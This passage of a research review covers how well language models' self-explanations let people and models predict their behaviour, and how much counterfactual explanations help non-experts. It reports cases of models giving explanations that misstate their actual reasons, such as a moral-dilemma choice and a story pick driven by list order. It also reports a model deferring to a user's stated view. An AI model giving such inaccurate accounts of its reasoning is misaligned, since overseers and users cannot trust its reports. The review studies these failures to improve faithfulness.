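In another test, the models were asked to list the decisive words first and then change only those. For the largest Qwen model, this made the explanations look more sensible to people but less accurate about the model. The share of edits that fell within passages people had marked as relevant to a film review's label rose from 54% to 60%, but the share that flipped the label fell from 94% to 83%.

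### Predicting a model from its explanation

A chatbot that can't locate its boundary may still describe its reasons well enough to be useful. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) adapted the simulation test to language models' explanations. People see one answer with its explanation, then predict the model's answers to related questions. A good explanation should apply to other questions and lead people to correct predictions.

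In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this test to 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They drew 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven data sets, on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, and on the tabular data sets both came from the data. For example, a model might judge whether one patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A predictor then predicts the model's answer about a similar but older patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

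A predictor that is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve, so the researchers divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right about 80 of 100 new patients without explanations and 86 with them, the explanations cut its errors from 20 to 14, a gain of 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanations made no difference, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

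The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across all 18 models, equivalent to an improvement of 4 to 11 percentage points in ordinary accuracy. However, the predictors were five other language models, and no people took part.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading them. The rate was highest for the smallest models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car going straight and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It chose to go straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, which contradicts that principle. A preference for sparing women would explain both choices. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

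Across all the models, the gain averaged only 6% on the moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes. In the income data, misleading explanations were more likely than usual when education or occupation was changed, but not when sex, race or age was. The misleading explanations therefore seem to have come more from the models' trouble describing how they used relevant facts than from concealing a bias.

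Some errors were unavoidable because the models didn't always give the same answer to the same question. But a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of 78%, while the model's explanations reached only 36%.

### Knowing the criteria but not the boundary

The two studies by Mayne's group gave models different tasks. Suppose a chatbot makes the bank's loan decisions and happens to follow the bank's formula. It refuses our applicant and explains that a debt of 15 is high for an income of 40. A reader can now guess that, with the same debt, the chatbot would approve somebody with an income of 60, who scores 1.5, and refuse somebody with an income of 30, who scores 0.3. But the explanation conveys only the criteria and not the threshold, so it doesn't help the reader predict the decision for an income of 45, which scores 0.9.

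The 2026 test rewards the first kind of knowledge. It sorted numbers into bands, such as "between 40 and 50 years old", so an explanation only had to place the boundary within a band. The predictor also had only two answers to choose from. In the 2025 test, the model had to pick, from more than a thousand cases, the closest one that would flip its answer. A model could therefore do fairly well on the 2026 test and badly on the 2025 test. Even the best explanations in the 2026 study left nearly two-thirds of the predictors' errors in place.

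A model can supply the criteria without special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for the others. They see this drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but such knowledge would account for only about a tenth of the benefit. Most of what helped the predictors was information that another capable model could also supply, presumably because both models know which facts usually matter for diabetes or income.

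*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar result for a reading-comprehension task. When Llama 3 reasoned step by step before answering, its reasoning improved predictions of its own later answers by 24 percentage points, but also improved predictions of other models' answers by 18 points. Explanations that models wrote after answering, the kind our doctor asked for, improved predictions by only 3 to 4 points.

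Tests of newer models give less reason to believe that models know themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer when a user objects, then compared the replies with what the models did. The study used nine sets of tests, and the models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so asking them about themselves did not make their predictions more accurate. The three newest models were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones. Models also predicted less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves.

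Self-explanations are least useful when the real cause is odd. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built software that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies to prompts, most of them from real chatbot users, then edits the prompt and runs it again to find the cause. In one case, a user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked for a story about two of them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its written reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when the software moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs.

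In a test on many such cases, explanations by two Qwen models didn't help any of five predictors, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks explains why this result differs from the 2026 result of Mayne's group. A patient's record has a few features with well-known effects, so a conventional explanation is often roughly right, but a conventional explanation of the story would mention popularity and miss the order of the list.

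### Do people predict better with explanations?

Far fewer studies have put these questions to people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) recruited 28 volunteers. The volunteers read a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They had to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, whatever they thought the right answer was, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The study used 50 starting questions, each with seven kinds of follow-up.

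| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes an assumption (a president of France instead of a king) | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Replaces a key word with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Changes a quantity ("all birds" to "some birds") | 82% | 84% |
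| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

By the formula above, people made about 5% fewer errors overall with the explanations. In a study this small, a difference of two percentage points could be due to chance or to people having a second look at the question. On follow-ups that changed an assumption, people did worse than a coin toss even with the explanation. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

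The volunteers' notes show how explanations helped or misled them. One explanation mentioned a national programme that provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils. A volunteer worked out from the word "eligible" that GPT-4 would not say every pupil is guaranteed lunch. This worked because the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. In another case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that it would rate police work as dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

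Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, using a larger set of questions. Explanations improved the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. On the questions people had answered, the model predictor agreed with them only about 60% of the time, while chance would give 50%. A large gain for model predictors is therefore weak evidence that people would benefit.

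Model predictors may also reach their answers differently from people. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, with and without several kinds of explanation. The explanations changed few of the predictions. On several data sets, the models predicted the classifier's output correctly more than 70% of the time given only the task and the names of the classes, even though the researchers had chosen texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. The models were apparently classifying the texts themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. This doesn't inflate the results of Mayne's group, because the gain formula subtracts whatever a predictor can do unaided. But a person who knows little about heart disease can't make predictions by doing the task themselves,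 and might need the explanation more.

### Training models to explain themselves

If the problem is that nothing in training rewards self-prediction, an obvious remedy is to reward it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this for the reasoning that models write before they answer. Their main experiments used planted cues:

1. They add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and run the model with and without it.
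2. A second model reads the reasoning that the first wrote with the cue present, and predicts what the first would answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to make clear whether the cue influenced the answer.
4. Training makes the model more likely to produce reasoning that leads to correct predictions, and less likely to produce reasoning that doesn't.

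The score, which combines how often the second model detects an influential cue with how often it correctly dismisses a harmless one, rose by 35 percentage points. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model detected 87% of influential cues, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

The training made the models more open about the cues' influence, but it wasn't designed to reduce that influence. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a spouse's last doughnut, and added that they thought it wasn't. The trained model first argued that it was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and answered "no". Before training, the model had given the same answer without mentioning that it was deferring to the user.

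The improvement was narrow. On ordinary follow-up questions without cues, training improved predictions by about 2 percentage points, and on two of four data sets the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from more informative reasoning. Training on questions with cues didn't help with ordinary questions, or vice versa. Training also did little for cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect, where the score rose from 53% to 57%. For cues in favour of an answer, it rose from 34% to 72%. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that likewise scores a self-explanation by how well an outside predictor can use it.

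Some fine-tuned models can report numerical weights for their choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment with models that had learned to choose between options using randomly chosen weights. The weights they reported correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, while reports from models without this training were almost unrelated to them. The trained models may have been recalling facts about themselves that they picked up in training rather than observing how they decided, though this may not matter to a reader who only wants the weights. The weights still don't show where a decision changes unless the reader also knows the threshold.

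Karvonen and colleagues got the broadest improvement, using a simpler task. They trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of questions of the form "If the prompt had been different in this way, would your answer have changed?" and took the correct yes-or-no answers from experiments. The models improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source, and on planted cues that the training hadn't included. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing a user's opinion would have changed its verdict on a moral question. Afterwards, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where it was correct and 9% of those where it was wrong. Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. Those explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

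Even the successful training didn't seem to give the models privileged knowledge of themselves. A Llama model trained on the same records predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did. So did Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone with access to a model can run the changed prompt instead of asking for a prediction. Our doctor could start a new conversation with a blood pressure of 110, or several if the chatbot's answers vary.

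## Do counterfactual explanations help non-experts understand a model?

People given counterfactual explanations usually predict a model's decisions slightly better than people given no explanation. They seldom do much better than people given another kind of explanation, although they often like counterfactuals more. The measured benefit depends on how researchers define understanding and what the comparison group sees.

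### How researchers measure understanding

The main measure is the simulation test, in which people predict the model's output on new cases. Suppose our applicant has read, "With a debt of 10 instead of 15, the bank would have approved your loan." We could ask whether the bank would approve somebody with an income of 40 and a debt of 9. This tests little more than reading if the applicant can still see the letter, so we could take it away to test what they have learned and remembered. A question about an income of 60 and a debt of 20 is harder with or without the letter, because the letter doesn't explain how income affects the decision.

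A second counterfactual would supply the missing information. "With an income of 47.5 instead of 40, the bank would have approved your loan" gives another point on the decision boundary, and two points determine a straight line. Along this line, an extra 7.5 thousand of income offsets an extra 5 thousand of debt, or 1.5 of income for every 1 of debt. Somebody with an income of 60 could therefore owe up to about 23, so the bank would approve them with a debt of 20. Few applicants would work this out, but the example shows that two counterfactuals can contain everything needed to predict a very simple model, and experiments test how much of that information people extract.

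Some researchers instead ask people about changed inputs, such as whether the bank would still refuse this applicant if the applicant's debt were 12. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people were slower and less accurate on such questions than when they predicted a system's recommendation. In another, people were worse at producing a change that would alter the output than at predicting the output. So someone who can predict the bank's decisions may still not know how to get a better one.

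Most studies also collect ratings. Warren and colleagues used two common scales, each with eight statements that people rate from 1 to 5 by how much they agree. The satisfaction scale includes "From the explanation, I understand how the app works." The trust scale includes "I am wary of the app", and agreeing with it lowers the trust score.

Ratings can't replace tests, because they measure whether people think they understand. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday mechanisms, and explanations of AI decisions seem to produce the same illusion. In 2021, Jasper van der Waa and colleagues published an experiment with a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. Some people received contrastive rules, which are similar to counterfactuals and explain why the app gave one piece of advice and not another. Others received examples of similar cases,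 or no explanation. Warren and colleagues report that people given the contrastive rules thought they understood the app better than the group without explanations did, but were no better at predicting its advice. They were good at identifying the feature that had decided the advice, so the rules had taught them something.

### How rarely researchers test people

Researchers publish most new methods without testing them on people. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 36 (31%) reported an experiment with people, and 25 (21%) tested the method the paper proposed. User studies had compared only 7 of the 100 methods in the review with another method. Many of the experiments also had too few participants or unsuitable statistics.

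A newer count covers all of explainable AI and gives a much worse figure, but that figure is probably too low. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, concluded that 128 of 18,254 papers from the past decade (0.7%) had tested their explanations on people. They read only the papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and their search terms omitted "user study", a very common name for such an experiment. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (2025) analyses 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%.

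The tests are often weak. Suh and colleagues found evaluations that did little more than ask people, yes or no, whether they thought a method was explainable. Others compared the new explanation with one that had obvious logical flaws. According to *Position*, most of the 607 papers lack a proper baseline or a placebo, such as the empty explanations in the Social Security experiment.

Papers that don't test people usually report computed scores, such as how many features a counterfactual changes or how far it is from the original case. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares these scores with people's ratings of the same explanations on three datasets. The correlations were generally weak and varied a lot between datasets. Participants weren't tested on their understanding, so the scores might still predict it, but that can't be assumed.

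### The drink-driving experiment

Warren and colleagues' drink-driving experiment is one of the more careful tests. They calculated in advance that they needed 126 people to detect a medium-sized effect, and recruited 127 online. The participants tried out SafeLimit, a made-up app that estimated whether a person was over the legal limit for driving. It applied a standard formula to five facts about the person: gender, weight, units of alcohol, length of the drinking session, and whether the stomach was full or empty.

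In the first part, people read 40 cases and predicted the app's answer to each. After each prediction, they saw the app's actual answer and a text that depended on their group. The counterfactual group (41 people) read, for example, that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 5. The causal group (43) read that 5 units had put him over the limit, and the control group (43) read only that he was over it. In the second part, everyone predicted another 40 cases without feedback or explanations. No one could see a case's explanation while predicting it, so any benefit had to come from what people had learned from earlier cases.

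| | Counterfactual | Causal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both parts | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 40 | 27.83 | 22.79 | 25.86 |
| Trust, from 8 to 40 | 26.15 | 20.21 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual group beat the control group by 4.6 percentage points. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers in 40. Counterfactuals removed about 11% of the errors, by the formula that Mayne's group used for language models' explanations. The causal group scored between the other two and did not differ clearly from either. Guessing between "over" and "under" would have given about 50%, so even the best group had only a rough idea of how the app worked.

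People were much more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted the app more after reading them. The causal group gave lower ratings than any other group, even though its predictions were, if anything, better than the control group's. A company that chose explanations by their ratings might conclude that giving a causal explanation was worse than giving none.

The counterfactual group may have done better simply because it saw more of the app's answers. The sentence about John gives the app's answer for the real John and for an imaginary John who drank 3 units. In the first part, the counterfactual group learned the app's answer for 80 cases, while the other groups learned it for 40. To find out whether the "if" form itself helps, researchers would need another comparison group that reads about a second, ordinary case each time.

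**Feature types.** People predicted more accurately for categorical features, which have a few separate values, than for continuous ones, which can take any value in a range. Their accuracy improved from the first part to the second for gender and for full or empty stomachs, but not for units, weight or drinking time. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of values matters more than the type. The cases contained 60 different drinking times and 36 weights but only 4 values for units, and people did better on units than on weight or time. Warren and colleagues suggest that software should use categorical features in its counterfactuals when it can. *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, by Warren, Smyth and Keane, presents a method based on this idea.

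The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. Participants improved on categorical features regardless of the kind of explanation, and the control group improved too, so the improvement probably came from practice. The choice of cases may also have made these questions easy. The researchers kept a case for the gender questions only if switching the person's gender reversed the app's answer. The same drinks give a woman a higher blood-alcohol level than a man of the same weight, so every woman in those questions must have been over the limit and every man under it. In the second part, each question also named the feature to consider. A participant who spotted the pattern could therefore get every gender question right without knowing how the app combined gender with other features, whereas there was no equally simple rule for weight.

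Warren's group later reported two experiments with over 330 people in total, and Warren, Byrne and Keane (2024) published an extended account in *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems*. According to *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), people in these experiments predicted more accurately with counterfactuals than with causal explanations or no explanation. That is a stronger result than in 2022, when the counterfactual and causal groups didn't clearly differ. But the total may include the 127 people from 2022, in which case only one of the two experiments was new.

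### Experiments in other settings

Other researchers have tried different tasks and comparison groups. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, again used alcohol and driving, and added chemical safety, which most people know little about. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, asked people to work out which of three predictions a model was most confident about. Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, had people play a game about finding a healthy diet for an imaginary alien. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, had people approve or refuse loan requests with a model's help. The table also includes Carrie Cai and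 colleagues' drawing experiment, described earlier.

| Study | People | Compared with | Result for counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celar and Byrne, predicting the AI's decisions | 731 in four experiments | Causal explanations | Rated more helpful, but predictions no more accurate |
| Celar and Byrne, making one's own decisions | Included in the 731 | Causal explanations | Decisions more accurate |
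| Le and colleagues | 180 | No explanation | Predictions more accurate, trust higher |
| Suffian and colleagues | 70, after excluding 31 | No explanation | Better diets, satisfaction and trust with one of two methods |
| Cau and Spano | 288 | No AI; AI alone; three other kinds of explanation | Harder to understand, but decisions more accurate |
| Cai and colleagues | 1,150 | No explanation; typical drawings of the intended object | No gain in self-rated understanding from similar drawings of other objects |

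The table mixes several outcomes that people often call "understanding". Le and colleagues tested predictions, Cai and colleagues' result is about what people thought they understood, and Cau and Spano measured whether people made the right decision about a loan. Ruth Byrne worked on both Celar's and Warren's experiments, so their similar findings about helpfulness and satisfaction come from closely connected researchers.

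### What the comparison group sees

Counterfactuals do best when compared with no explanation, but that baseline is sometimes very easy to beat. In Le and colleagues' experiment, a model predicted whether people earned less than $50,000 and gave each prediction a confidence score. In one example, the score was 57.8% for a person in a service job. A table showed that the score would have been 42.1% if the person had been a skilled specialist and 30.1% if they had been a manager. Participants then saw three people who differed only in which of these occupations they had, and chose the one for whom the model would be most confident.

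The table stayed in view, so participants could read the answer off it. The control group saw the same three people and the model's prediction, but no confidence scores. Ninety people took this test, and another ninety took a similar one about which employees would leave a company. In both, people with counterfactuals did clearly better than the control group. This shows that most people can use a counterfactual when they need the information in it, but it is weaker evidence that they learned how the model works.

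Le and colleagues analysed 1,112 written reasons that people gave for their answers, which suggest that many didn't understand the model. People often looked for the example most like the question and copied its answer. That works when the explanation lists every occupation, but it can fail for continuous features such as pay. In one question, three employees had daily pay rates of 200, 201 and 247. The model was more confident that somebody would leave if their rate was lower, but one participant picked 247 because it was closest to 400, a rate in the explanation. Other participants declined to answer because the explanation described a sales representative and the question described a lab technician, even though the trend was the same for both.

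People also made mistakes about categorical features whose categories were numbered. In the company test, 39 of the 41 errors people made about these features when using the tables came from assuming a steady trend, for example that a higher job level always meant higher confidence. This is another reason to doubt that categorical features are easy in themselves, since two job levels called "junior" and "senior" might be easier to understand than five numbered ones.

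The comparison in the alien game also gave counterfactuals an advantage. Players chose amounts of five kinds of leaf, and a model predicted whether the alien would thrive. Its health depended on the second leaf, provided there was enough of the fourth and fifth. The explanation groups could press a help button that suggested a better diet, while the control group got no hints. Players with one of the two counterfactual methods found better diets than the control group, but the suggestions had given them part of the answer. Suffian and colleagues also asked players which leaves mattered, which is a better test of whether they understood the model.

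Counterfactuals do not always help people more than no explanation. Suffian and colleagues describe two studies with different results. In an earlier study of the original alien game, by Ulrike Kuhl and colleagues, counterfactuals helped players compared with no explanation. In an experiment by Xinyue Dai and colleagues, people made predictions and diagnoses about farming and about an abstract subject. They were about equally accurate with counterfactuals, "if you do this, that will happen" explanations and plain descriptions, and rated all three as about equally helpful.

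The advantage of counterfactual explanations usually shrinks or disappears when they are compared with other explanations. In an experiment by Brian Lim and colleagues (2009), which both Keane's and Warren's groups discuss, all four types of explanation were better than no explanation, but the counterfactual type was not appreciably better than the rest. This fits the drink-driving result. Much of what people gain from a counterfactual may come from learning which feature mattered, which they can also learn from other explanations.

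### What people already know

Familiarity with a subject can help or hinder people's judgements. Celar and Byrne found that when the AI's decisions were correct, people made more accurate judgements about a familiar subject, alcohol and driving, than about an unfamiliar one, chemical safety, and thought the explanations more helpful. When the AI was wrong, they made fewer accurate judgements about the familiar subject and thought the explanations less helpful. Accuracy was lower for the familiar subject even when their task was to predict what the AI would decide.

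Participants apparently relied on what they knew about drinking, which agreed with the AI only when the AI was right. Someone new to chemical safety has less knowledge to rely on and may accept the AI's pattern without questioning it. Similarly, a loan officer might find it harder than a newcomer to predict a model that had learned to approve people with high debts. This would matter most for doctors, judges and others who know their own field well but aren't experts in AI.

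People's knowledge of a subject also affects which explanations they can use. Xinru Wang and Ming Yin compared counterfactuals, similar cases and two kinds of feature weights on tasks about reoffending and forest cover. Most people have some idea of what makes reoffending likely, but few know how soil and altitude relate to types of forest. Cau and Spano report that when people knew something about the subject, lists of how much each feature contributed to a prediction most improved their understanding, awareness of the model's uncertainty and well-placed trust. These lists may work best for people who can check them against their own expectations. The result is evidence against the idea that counterfactuals suit everyone because people often explain things to each other that way.

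### Predicting a model or making a decision

Celar and Byrne's first two experiments differed mainly in the task. When people predicted the AI's decisions, counterfactuals were no better than causal explanations, but when people made their own decisions, counterfactuals led to more accurate ones. The AI was correct in both experiments, so the right answers were the same. People who must decide for themselves may think harder about the alternative that a counterfactual describes. The difference may also be partly due to chance, because a clear result in one experiment and an unclear one in another don't prove that the effects differ.

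Cau and Spano's participants also made their own decisions. Each judged eight loan requests, and those in the counterfactual group saw the model's prediction and its explanation together. People thought counterfactuals were harder to understand than the other explanations, but made more accurate decisions overall when they had them. This is the reverse of the insulin experiment, where people felt they understood more than they did. When the model was right, people with counterfactuals followed it more often and found the task less tiring. If a model is usually right, following it more often improves decisions even for someone who doesn't understand it, so the higher accuracy is weak evidence of better understanding. Cau and Spano write at one point that counterfactuals only "potentially" improved overall accuracy.

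Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 studies of people who made decisions with an AI's help. The studies covered several kinds of explanation, including feature weights, similar cases and counterfactuals. To compare different tasks, Haag expressed each gain in standard deviations, a measure of how much people in a study typically differ from one another. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.5 would mean 5 more correct answers in 100.

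People who received an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people who worked alone, by 0.52 on average. Almost all of this benefit seems to come from the predictions, because people who saw the same predictions without explanations did only 0.09 worse than those who got both, or about one fewer correct answer in 100 in our example.

| Explanations compared with the AI's output alone | Average gain | Range compatible with the data |
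|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Feature weights and similar explanations | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature weights had a clearly positive average effect, but the differences between the three kinds of explanation could easily be due to chance. The range for counterfactuals is wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm. So the analysis gives no good reason to prefer one kind for every task, and it doesn't show that counterfactuals are useless.

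Even the small overall gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers excluded some people afterwards or didn't explain how they assigned people to groups. The average gain over the AI's output alone was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer clearly different from zero. Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, so the 0.28 figure is uncertain.

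These results are compatible with the drink-driving experiment, because Haag left out studies in which people predicted a model's decisions and studies in which the explanation came only after the task. On Haag's scale, the 4.6-point advantage of counterfactuals over plain statements is almost 0.6, based on the averages and standard deviations that Warren and colleagues report. (They print an effect size of 0.22, which doesn't match those figures.) The 0.6 looks much larger than 0.09 because participants' scores were close together. It also measures how well people learned to predict an app, rather than how well they improved on its advice.

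A counterfactual explanation might help people predict a model's decisions but not catch its mistakes. From "With a debt of 10, the bank would have approved your loan", a loan officer can learn where the model's decision changes, but not whether this applicant would repay. To catch a mistake, the officer would have to notice that the model's boundary is in the wrong place, which takes knowledge of lending that the counterfactual doesn't supply. An officer with that knowledge may spot the mistake from the counterfactual, but one without it can do little except follow the model or ignore it.

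Haag explains the mixed results with cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when information comes in a form that suits the task. When people have to classify something quickly, a hypothetical case may only give them more to think about. Haag cites an experiment on medical images in which people performed better, with less mental effort, when given the reasons for the model's answer than when given explanations that included hypothetical changes. Counterfactuals may be more useful when people have time to explore a system and learn from it, as in the alien game. A refused applicant isn't classifying anybody and mainly needs to know what the bank would do if their own figures changed. The simulation tests are closer to this situation than Haag's studies are, although most of the tests use strangers' cases.

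## Which kinds of counterfactual do non-experts understand best?

People seem to find counterfactuals easier to use when they give a range of values for each feature rather than a single value. In a large experiment on loan decisions, people who saw ranges answered questions about a model much more accurately. In a second experiment, which also tested people without an explanation in front of them, ranges did not make them better at predicting the model's decisions. Some studies have measured only which explanations people like, which is different from how well they understand them.

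### Points and ranges

In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared counterfactuals that give a range of values with counterfactuals that give exact values. They trained a tree ensemble on loan data with four features: the applicant's monthly income, a co-applicant's income, the size of the loan and its length. Their software, FACET, explained each refusal with either exact values, such as an income of $854, or ranges, such as $412 to $1,013.

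Each of the 252 participants saw only one type, in one of three formats: a table, sentences or number lines. They answered 12 questions, four of each kind, with the explanation still on the screen:

- Which of two changes, if either, is most likely to get this application approved?
- Would the model approve a new applicant with these details?
- The model has now approved your changed application. Which of its values, if it changed slightly, would be most likely to cause a refusal?

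| | Ranges | Points | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 9.24 | 5.46 | 0.47 |
| Self-rated understanding, from 0 to 25 | 18.33 | 13.49 | 0.20 |
| Predictions made with high confidence, out of 4 | 2.17 | 1.31 | 0.15 |

The effect size, partial eta squared, is the share of the variation in people's scores that the type of explanation accounts for, after excluding the effects of format. All three effects are large by the usual standards. Judging from the reported standard errors, the gap in correct answers is about 1.8 standard deviations, roughly three times the advantage of counterfactuals over plain statements in the drink-driving experiment.

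Part of the gap comes from how badly people did with points. Guessing would have produced about 4.3 correct answers if a prediction counted as correct whenever it was on the right side. The questions also suited ranges. For the third kind of question, the researchers moved one value close to the end of its range, so people with ranges could read off the answer, while people with points had no way of knowing it.

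Participants' descriptions of how they answered suggest that ranges have a more general benefit. Of the 125 people given points, 45 judged an application by how close it was to the counterfactual. This can fail, because a nearby case may be on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Of the 127 people given ranges, 59 checked whether the values fell inside them, and 42 considered how much room a value had left, which several called "wiggle room". An applicant deciding whether to apply again needs this kind of check.

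Ranges can also mislead. The bank would approve our applicant with any income between 49 and 51 and any debt between 14 and 16, but it would also approve an income of 60. A reader could easily mistake 51 for the maximum, because the range shows which values guarantee approval but not what happens outside it.

The format made no clear difference to the number of correct answers, but people took about 6 minutes to answer the questions with number lines and 8 with sentences. The wording of an explanation may therefore matter less than its content. However, the three formats shared the same colours and layout, and a bolder design might have had more effect.

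Many participants understood what an explanation recommended but not why. Some counterfactuals called for a lower income or a larger loan, and 69 of the 252 people were confused about the reasons for the suggested values. A few suspected that the lender was predatory.

### Predicting the model without the explanation

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, gave ranges a harder test. They asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of an AI that used ten facts about each house. One group got no explanations and another got feature weights. The other two got counterfactuals, as points or as ranges, showing what would have lowered the AI's valuation by 50,000. The experiment had three parts:

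1. For 20 houses, people saw the facts, the AI's valuation and any explanation, then estimated the real price.
2. For another 20, they saw only the facts. They estimated both the real price and the AI's valuation, and got the answers and any explanation afterwards.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. In half of these cases, the researchers hid three of the ten facts.

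In the first part, the range group's estimates were closer to the real prices than those of the group without explanations, by about 0.16 standard deviations. The point group's advantage was 0.12, which could be due to chance. In the second part, no group was clearly better than any other at estimating the price or the AI's valuation. In the third part, the range group let the AI decide more often than the group without explanations did, but this difference disappeared when some facts were hidden.

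In Röber and colleagues' study, ranges beat having no explanation but did not differ significantly from points or feature weights, so the results don't establish their conclusion that ranges are superior to the other explanations. Participants earned only £1.50, plus a chance of a £50 gift card, for judging 70 houses in about 25 minutes, so some may have skimmed the explanations.

Both papers describe their results as evidence about understanding, but they measured different things.

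| Test | Explanation on screen? | What people judged | Ranges compared with points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VanNostrand and colleagues | Yes | The model's decisions | Much better |
| Röber and colleagues, first part | Yes | The real price | No clear difference |
| Röber and colleagues, second part | No | The AI's valuation and the real price | No clear difference |

The loan questions tested whether people could apply an explanation to the case it explained. The second part of the house-price experiment tested whether many explanations had taught people how the AI valued houses in general. That is hard to learn from these ranges, because each covered only a tenth of a feature's full span around one counterfactual house. People also had to name a figure, whereas the loan model only approved or refused.

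In the first part of the house-price experiment, as in Cau and Spano's loan task, people could do well by following the AI without understanding it. The AI's valuation was on the screen, and the range group may simply have relied on it more.

A refused applicant cares mostly about their own case, so the loan experiment is the better guide to what the bank's letter should include. The house-price experiment is more relevant to a loan officer who works with the same model every day.

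Ranges may help mainly because they contain more information than a single point. VanNostrand and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Clara Bove and colleagues in which people understood a loan model better with several counterfactual points than with one. Neither of the range studies compared a range with a set of points, so the benefit may not be specific to ranges.

### The closest case or a typical one

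An explanation with a single counterfactual can show the closest case that would change the decision or a more typical one. Ulrike Kuhl and colleagues compared the two in 2022 with their game about feeding aliens. VanNostrand and colleagues report that players learned faster from the closest counterfactuals than from ones chosen to be plausible. According to Delaney and colleagues, Kuhl's study found no sign that players could tell the two kinds apart.

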